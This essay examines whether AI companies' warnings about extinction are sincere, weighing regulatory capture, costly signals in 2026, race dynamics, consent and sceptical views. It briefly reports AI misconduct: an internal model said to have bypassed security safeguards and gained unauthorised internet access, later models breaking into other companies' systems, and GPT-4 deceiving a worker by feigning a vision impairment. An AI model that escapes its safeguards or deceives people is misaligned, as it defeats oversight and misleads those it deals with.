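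The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in it (Fortune, 2025).

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, also thinks Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic, but he wants the government to do more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried. He objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, leaving its competitors to pay for catching up.

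Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and they will hardly be independent if the company's own investors pay them as much as the staff.

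Sacks worries that Anthropic's proposed rules would be too heavy, while Karpf worries that they would be too weak. Both could be right if the rules were hard on start-ups and easy on Anthropic. But a rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good one. Bengio and colleagues, most of whom had no AI company to protect, also asked for outside auditors with deep access, and went further by proposing licences. To show that a proposal amounts to regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that it burdens competitors without making the public much safer.

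The distraction argument comes mainly from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged people to focus on such harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in the journal Nature that year, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, also called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when rich countries treat extinction as the most important risk, they attract more investment to the digital economy while ignoring people who are already suffering, particularly in the global South.

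Companies could benefit if warnings about superintelligence distract from the harms AI causes now. The victims of those harms can sue, and rules against such harms would affect products already on sale, while a rule about superintelligence might cost companies nothing for years.

### Who warns and who does not

AI companies did not invent the fear that AI could cause human extinction. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades and are older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he conceded, however, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate the risks to promote a product.

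If extinction talk were good advertising for AI, most companies that sell it would presumably use such talk. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, compared what leaders at eight groups of developers had said up to November 2025. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not neutral, but it would have little reason to understate how often companies agree with it.

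| Developer | What its leaders had said about extreme risks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned regularly and without prompting |
| OpenAI | Warned sometimes, in a more optimistic tone by 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders warned regularly in interviews; Google's did not |
| Meta | Rarely raised them, and argued most strongly against the idea |
| xAI | Elon Musk warned repeatedly; the company itself did not |
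| DeepSeek | Said nothing at first, though staff began to speak about AI's dangers in late 2025 |
| Z.ai | The company said nothing, but its chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely discussed them |

Senior figures at several large technology companies have played down the risks of AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

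This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan to frighten the public. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had more to gain from warnings than Google or Meta did. A young company has to persuade investors that its technology will matter, and it may attract idealistic staff by promising to handle a dangerous technology well. Google and Meta were already very profitable, and frightened politicians might have regulated their existing businesses.

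Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his tone several times. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, he said that AI would "most likely" lead to the end of the world. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. By September 2026 he was again talking about slowing down. A cynic would say Altman warned when OpenAI needed attention and stopped when regulation became likely. Alternatively, he may have become less worried as early models proved manageable, and more worried when later ones broke into other companies' systems. We can't tell which explanation is right from public statements alone.

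People who have left the companies, such as Hinton and Coxon, have less reason to advertise them. Coxon resigned about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Employees who resign usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned, so leaving then can be expensive. But some people who leave still have a commercial interest in AI. After leaving OpenAI, Jan Leike joined Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever founded another AI company. The departures show that some insiders are sincere, but they provide little evidence about the executives who stayed.

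### What the warnings cost in 2026

One way to judge sincerity is to look for costly signals, which are actions that someone would not pay for unless they held the belief they state. Suppose a safety measure would improve the reputations of two companies by an amount worth $10 million to each. One of them also believes in the danger and values the reduction in risk at another $30 million. If the measure costs $5 million, both companies adopt it, so adoption doesn't show which one believes in the danger. If it costs $20 million, only the believer adopts it. If it costs $60 million, neither does, so a company's refusal to make a very large sacrifice does not prove that it is insincere.

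On this view, the warnings of June 2026 committed the companies to very little. Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause, and OpenAI proposed an international organisation with the power to slow development. Within about two weeks, both had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 and raised usage limits for paying programmers. The Next Web wrote that calling for international coordination "costs nothing", whereas filings and product launches are real commitments.

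In September Altman ruled out a share offering by OpenAI in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI also had financial reasons for this apparent sacrifice. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that the company was already leaning towards a delay in June, after shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped and then tumbled on their debut. Markets were still unsettled in September, and a public panic about AI is a bad time to sell shares in an AI company. Delaying the offering also did not require OpenAI to build anything more slowly.

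OpenAI's decision to delay training its most powerful models that month is better evidence, since a delay can let rivals catch up. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A company might respond to such an incident just to protect itself, whatever it believed about extinction.

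Investors also reacted after Amodei called on Saturday 12 September for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman and Musk expressed support. On Monday 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3%, AMD's 4% and Micron's about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10%, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

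These falls count against the claim that warnings are good advertising, at least when a warning comes with a call to slow down. Other news may have contributed. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, points to oil above $108 a barrel, a 5% yield on ten-year US government bonds and fears of higher interest rates. But shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning, which general pessimism among investors would not explain. The analyst Gil Luria's explanation was that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips, while companies that buy them could stop building data centres and save the money.

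The falls in share prices are weaker evidence of the companies' sincerity, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, and their suppliers and investors bore the immediate losses. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was under way, because neither company had announced a halt to training.

Anthropic then went ahead with its own offering, which Karpf had already cited as proof that Amodei's worries came second to commercial ambition. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), but had fallen below $83 by 24 November. Going public gave Anthropic new shareholders who want growth. Whether it proves insincerity is less clear, since a company that thinks it must stay at the frontier to make AI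 safer also needs money to do so.

On 30 November Anthropic announced limits on its own model development. It had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for the whole industry.

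Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened and closed up about 16% at $106.45, their highest close so far. A company that cared only about its share price would gladly have made the same announcement if it had known how investors would respond, but it could not have known. The shares had been below their offer price the week before, and calls for a slowdown had hurt AI shares in September. Whether an announcement is a costly signal depends on the cost the company expects when it decides, and a delay in training risked losing customers to OpenAI.

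The rise may also have had little to do with the limits. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that the stock had made its second double-digit daily gain in a row, so the recovery began before the announcement. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken this as a sign of a powerful new model. Part of the news may also have been old. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft.

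The companies gave up something in 2026, but little compared with the danger they described. Moving over 100 skilled people away from building models is probably the hardest of these measures to explain as publicity. The warnings also won Anthropic little goodwill among the people most worried about AI. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

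### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious their impact would be.

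The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines mostly did not lower ratings of immediate harms, although they should have if attention to extinction crowded out other concerns.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
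|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of Hoes and Gilardi's results supports the distraction claim, a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms in their second study. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses produces some striking results by chance, and the adjusted value for this drop was slightly above 0.05. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones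 whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics such as Hanna and Bender also worry about what governments, funders and journalists do over several years. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a small regulator can investigate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

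### Sincere and self-interested at once

Krueger described company leaders as both frightened and greedy, whereas much of this dispute assumes they are one or the other. In Krueger's account, they fear what they are building and would like somebody to stop the race, but they also want to make "tons of money" and believe that others will build it if they do not. Karpf, who is much more hostile to Anthropic's proposals, also thinks Amodei believes them.

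Self-interest can also shape a sincere belief, so proposals can favour the people who make them without anyone lying. Someone who is afraid of AI and owns a large share of an AI company will find some remedies easier to believe in than others. Rules that every competitor must follow will seem sensible, and so will continuing to build, but closing the company will seem naive.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies in September 2026 to slow down without asking for anything in return. Anthropic's six-week delay partly met that demand and is some evidence that its leaders mean what they say, but it does not show that the laws they want would be good. Even if Sacks is right that those laws would hurt start-ups, AI could still be as dangerous as Anthropic says.

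## The view that careful companies reduce the risk by continuing to build

Dario Amodei regards building AI as Anthropic's main way of making AI safer. A company in a competitive trap keeps building because it would lose too much by stopping. Amodei thinks a careful company should keep building even if stopping would do it no harm, because the world would be in more danger without it. People who share this view can warn of a catastrophe and train a stronger model without contradicting themselves.

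### The case for taking part

Amodei joined the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and soon concluded that it would also bring serious risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls thinking that developers could change the chance of disaster, which some people saw as fixed. In his view, it depended on which safeguards they added against misuse, how carefully they trained a model and looked inside it, and whether they held it back when something looked wrong.

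That alone would not justify founding an AI company, since the safest choice might be for nobody to build the technology. But Amodei does not think everyone will abstain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This replacement argument assumes that worse developers will take the place of any careful one that leaves. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), thinks that people who invoke China this way overlook how little its leaders would want to destroy the world.

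Amodei also believes that safety researchers need advanced models to study. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. This argument supports Anthropic's strategy less than it used to, because Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could learn a great deal from them without building stronger ones. He accepts this, and it is one of his reasons for wanting to slow down.

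Some people want careful companies to be ahead when AI development reaches a later, more dangerous stage. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause but describes a backup plan in case nobody can arrange one. The careful companies would stop just short of superintelligence and "burn the lead", using their very advanced models to help with alignment research until a reckless rival caught up. The plan works only if they have a lead, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's to be less than a month.

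Amodei thinks a careful company can also influence its rivals by starting a "race to the top", his name for competition that pushes companies towards safer practices. Other developers can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic paid a team to work on it for years with no commercial return and published the results.

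Recruitment gives rivals a stronger reason to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. Many people join Anthropic because of one of these practices. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries about false signals. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise one of its practices even if it did not affect their choice, and rivals would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. Rivals would also have the most reason to copy what candidates can see, which may not be what prevents disasters. The evidence that the mechanism works comes mainly from Amodei's experience.

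### How acceleration could cancel the benefit

Suppose three developers are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI, and each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does so. The total risk is 20%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, the total falls to (10 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3, or about 16.7%. But if its presence also makes the other two hurry, and their risk rises to 25% each, the total returns to (10 + 25 + 25) ÷ 3, or 20%.

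| Effect of the careful company | Its own risk | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careful company | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Rivals do not react | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Rivals copy some of its precautions | 10% | 15% | 13.3% |
| Rivals speed up | 10% | 25% | 20% |

Because there are two rivals, a change in their risk affects the overall risk twice as much as the same change in the careful company's risk. More generally, if the careful company arrives first with probability p and reduces its own risk from R to r, each rival's risk can rise by p(R − r)/(1 − p) before the benefit disappears. In the example, that limit is 5 percentage points. It would be 10 points if the careful company had an even chance of arriving first, and 1.1 points if it had a 10% chance.

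The formula favours a careful company that is ahead, but a leading company probably also does the most to make others hurry. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that a leader can do more to raise other companies' standards but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Nobody has measured this acceleration well. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI then started one with ChatGPT. This suggests that one company's restraint may not prevent a race. Later evidence is less favourable to the argument that careful companies should keep building. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an earlier interview in which Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other organisations, but by 2024 Anthropic was presenting Claude 3 as better than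 OpenAI's GPT-4.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, about Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. His reply is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business can still accelerate an AI race.

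Some of the competitors cited in the replacement argument may exist because their founders accepted it. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group had a reason to think its own company would be the responsible one, and each added another competitor. More competitors meant more danger in Gan's model. But losing the skills of Anthropic's founders may have slowed OpenAI for a time.

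Amodei has called the years since he left OpenAI almost "a side-by-side experiment" between two ways of building AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic competed for the same customers and researchers throughout, so comparing them cannot show what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

### Whether safety practices have spread

If Anthropic made its rivals safer, that could outweigh a good deal of acceleration. The best-documented example of such influence is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Amodei said in 2025 that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

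In fact, the frameworks spread more slowly. According to Häggström's references, OpenAI published its framework on 18 December 2023, 90 days after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of which had announced theirs that year.

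The timing of OpenAI's document is consistent with it having copied Anthropic, but the same people may also have influenced both companies. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that he developed and pitched the basic idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. He did not join Anthropic full-time until 2025. Several companies could therefore have produced similar documents without copying Anthropic.

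Governments probably had more influence on the later frameworks. In May 2024, the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, 20 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Some may have signed because they expected to write one anyway, and the promise did not get every company to publish. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

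Laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers now require safety frameworks. These rules drew on what companies had already written, so the effects of imitation and regulation are hard to separate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for those laws. Anthropic may therefore have influenced reluctant rivals more through legislators than by example. There is less direct evidence about public pressure, but companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

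Companies copied the idea of having a safety framework much more than they copied the contents of each other's frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for every criterion would have scored 54%. At least one company had already committed to each of those practices, so technical difficulty does not easily explain why the others had not.

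Anthropic scored 75% for documenting a dedicated executive in charge of risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the rest scored zero. These scores, too, cover only what companies wrote down. Appointing such an executive is the sort of practice a race to the top should spread, since other industries have done it for years and it needs no scientific breakthrough. The role would also give somebody inside the company the standing to object to a profitable launch.

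Anthropic (2026) reports that other companies have also adopted classifiers like its own, which are programs that screen users' requests and models' answers for help with biological weapons. They cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers, so adopting them takes more commitment than publishing a document. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

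When one company weakens its safety commitments, others can follow. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but they welcomed Anthropic's new pledge to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is similar.

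### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that it draws rivals into both races. This might be worthwhile if the best practices on offer were enough to prevent a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate".

In the three-company example, suppose Anthropic believes it has cut its risk from 20% to 10% but has only cut it to 18%. The total risk then falls by just 0.7 percentage points, and a one-point increase in each rival's risk would cancel that reduction. A careful company is likely to overestimate its progress in this way because it is judging its own work on a problem that nobody has solved.

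Karnofsky answers the charge of inadequacy by rejecting the assumption that developers must either adopt dramatically better measures or face almost certain disaster. If risk falls steadily as precautions improve, a company that leads several developers to make moderate improvements has done real good, even if the remaining danger is far too high. Whether he is right depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment requires a major scientific advance, better procedures do little and the time lost to racing could be decisive. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic looks very good if its present approaches can solve the problem, but that everyone's prospects look grim if they can't.

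Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. It may be hard to tell when that point has come. Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can neither show convincingly that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. A company with a commercial interest in continuing will find it easy to do so during such a period.

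Mowshowitz also questions whether Anthropic needs to lead, since a company in second place can set an example too. Amodei agrees, but says that in his experience setting an example is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. This is plausible for recruiting, because researchers want to work on the best models, but it does not show that each new model has to beat every rival's.

Companies also have options between racing and leaving the field. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals do not follow. The company would keep its researchers and customers, so it would not have left the field to others. It would fall somewhat behind, and it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing too.

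### Gambling with people who have not agreed

Even if a careful company lowers the risk, it is still taking part in something that could kill people who never agreed to it. Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI developers have an even stronger duty to hold back, because they do not know the probability of disaster, they are risking eight billion lives, and, unlike the driver, they have not asked the people at risk for permission.

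Setting an acceptable level of risk for each model is also not enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for what advanced AI might bring. Häggström points out that if this were the limit for each release, the risks would accumulate across models and companies. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than not by the 35th release.

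Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In 2025 he saw no sign of either condition. He does not demand that every person have a veto, as patients do in medicine. Such a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, including most of the technology that has made societies rich.

Defenders of the careful company can reply that the taxi comparison leaves out competitors. Nobody jumps the gap if the taxi driver waits, but if one AI company waits, others may go ahead, and the public faces the danger either way. Most people would presumably prefer a risk of 16.7% to one of 20%. But they can prefer the smaller of two dangers without agreeing to either. Häggström accepts that "someone else will do it" partly explains what companies do, but denies that it excuses them. He compares this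 reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

Refusing to build AI would also affect people without their consent, including patients it might have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a serious consideration for the public in deciding whether AI should be built, but it doesn't give any company the right to decide for them. Amodei writes that society "must have a say", and hopes that slower progress will leave time for public debate.

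Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the AI companies, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors. He argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to "*change the circumstances*". On this view, a company that says it has no choice but to race has a duty to the public to try hard to end the race, and should be willing to lose money to do so.

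### Why worried employees stay

Individual employees also have to decide whether to continue. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports Coxon's view that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon decided this was not a good enough reason and left the industry. Hubinger shared his fears but stayed, saying Anthropic was "trying its best".

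Their jobs may explain some of the difference. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his work helped make models more capable. Hubinger works on alignment, and if he left, Anthropic would probably keep building models with less expertise in controlling them. Two people who agree about the risk could therefore reasonably make opposite choices. Alexander opposes the idea that every worried employee should resign, partly because he wants careful companies to have strong alignment teams if a global pause never comes.

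Staff can also change what their company does. Karnofsky describes how Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes it would not have succeeded without the safety framework and people whose job was to push for the work. Outsiders can't see most work of this kind, and employees who resign give up the chance to do it.

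Staying also has a drawback, because an employee who waits for a better moment to object may find that it never comes. Unvested shares and loyalty to colleagues make it easier to keep waiting. Resigning can also publicize the danger in a way that staying cannot. Coxon's resignation brought it to a vast audience, and four days later Amodei called for slower progress, although he cited the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was improving itself, not the resignation.

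## The view that the evidence does not yet justify costly measures

The explanations so far assume that AI is dangerous enough to need much stronger safety measures than it has. Some experts doubt this. If AI will change the world slowly, or if nobody yet knows which rules would help, today's modest measures may be roughly what the evidence supports.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

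Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the models improve quickly. Before a new capability changes the economy, somebody has to build a product around it, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations have to change their procedures. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

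In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that writing code, for example, was only about a third of a software engineer's job before AI took much of it over. People still have to decide what to build, and to check and maintain the result. His team also found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but much less useful if any task might fail.

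Slow adoption protects people from sudden economic upheaval but not from attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to reform itself. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They propose countering misuse through resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source. Companies that sell synthetic biological material could screen orders, and governments could track dangerous substances. Hospitals, schools and power grid operators could use AI to find flaws in their systems before attackers do.

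They prefer this to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands by restricting what companies may release. Nuclear nonproliferation is very expensive, but it is somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted more than a few months' protection would have to control research and publication too. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because it could help criminals. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

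But encryption mostly protects people, while some AI capabilities may favour attackers. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, give the example of engineered viruses, against which defences might not be ready in time. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal if defenders used it well. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this when they describe testing before release as a modest measure.

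Resilience also needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, which Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government is bad at organising. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides support. So their view justifies lighter rules for AI companies, but not what governments have done.

### LeCun's doubts about language models

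Yann LeCun argues that today's methods will not produce the feared systems. In a 2023 paper that Brookings quotes, he and the computer scientist Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language could not come close to human intelligence, however long it was trained. They wanted machines to learn by interacting directly with the world. In 2024 LeCun said that general intelligence would take years or decades and was "not going to be an event". If he is right, people will have time to learn from the mistakes of weaker systems.

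Many researchers shared some of these doubts. Brookings cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Later progress does not strictly refute LeCun, because developers have not only scaled models up but also had them practise on problems with checkable answers. But his argument is less reassuring than it was, because a system can break into computers without understanding the physical world as a person does.

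### What a delay could cost

Slower progress could lead to more deaths. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, delaying it by one year would mean 10 million more deaths. To save that many lives on average, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by the roughly 8 billion people alive).

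That threshold is low for anyone who shares the median AI researcher's 5% estimate and thinks an extra year would help, but it is too high for someone who thinks the year would make no difference. People who agree about the value of life can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much the extra time would improve safety.

How much society loses by slowing AI also depends on what delays new cures. Narayanan points out that clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of participants. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a more capable model will add few cures. He also thinks that existing models already hold much of AI's economic potential, which people will realise gradually as they adapt. The two sceptical arguments are therefore hard to combine, because the more slowly society absorbs AI, the less it loses when developers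 slow down their newest models and leave existing ones in use. Society would lose more from a ban on new data centres, which would also limit the use of existing models.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Rules adopted early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", as One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains. More than 100 experts reviewed the science for the report, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments still have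 to decide how much evidence is enough.

Suppose a safety rule would cost a country $10 billion. If the danger is real, a year without a working rule brings a 10% chance of a $200 billion disaster. After that year, the country will know whether the danger is real and will pay for the rule only if it is. Waiting therefore costs nothing if the danger is imaginary, and an average of $30 billion if it is real ($20 billion in expected damage plus $10 billion for the later rule). Acting now costs $10 billion either way, so it is the better choice if the probability that the danger is real is more than one-third.

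An early rule might not work, though. If it has an even chance of working, and the country must pay for a second rule when the first fails, acting now is worthwhile only if the danger is at least two-thirds likely.

| Chance that the early rule works | Threshold if the yearly chance of disaster is 10% | Threshold if the yearly chance of disaster is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 67% | 40% |

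Faster AI progress means more can go wrong while a government waits, but it also makes rules written today more likely to become outdated. Requirements that take effect only when a model reaches a given capability, which Bengio and 24 colleagues proposed in 2024, partly avoid this problem. Governments can also require companies to disclose more, which costs little and shortens the wait for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want reducing uncertainty to be a major goal of AI policy.

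### What researchers could have done with a pause in 2023

Someone could be very worried about AI in 2023 and still see no point in a pause. Amodei thinks that studying the models of the time revealed little about dangerous ones, and compares it to researching human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

The comparison is too harsh. Brookings describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4, the leading model in early 2023, to get past an online check for robots by hiring a person. The model pretended to have a vision impairment to get the worker to help. Researchers could have learned something about deception from cases like this, even if the model could not carry out a sustained plot.

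Amodei's argument is stronger as a point about timing. A pause in 2023 would have delayed both the first models that were really useful for studying the danger and the first ones capable of causing a catastrophe, so alignment researchers would have had no more time between the two. A slowdown in 2026 gives them more time to work with the useful models before any model could cause a catastrophe.

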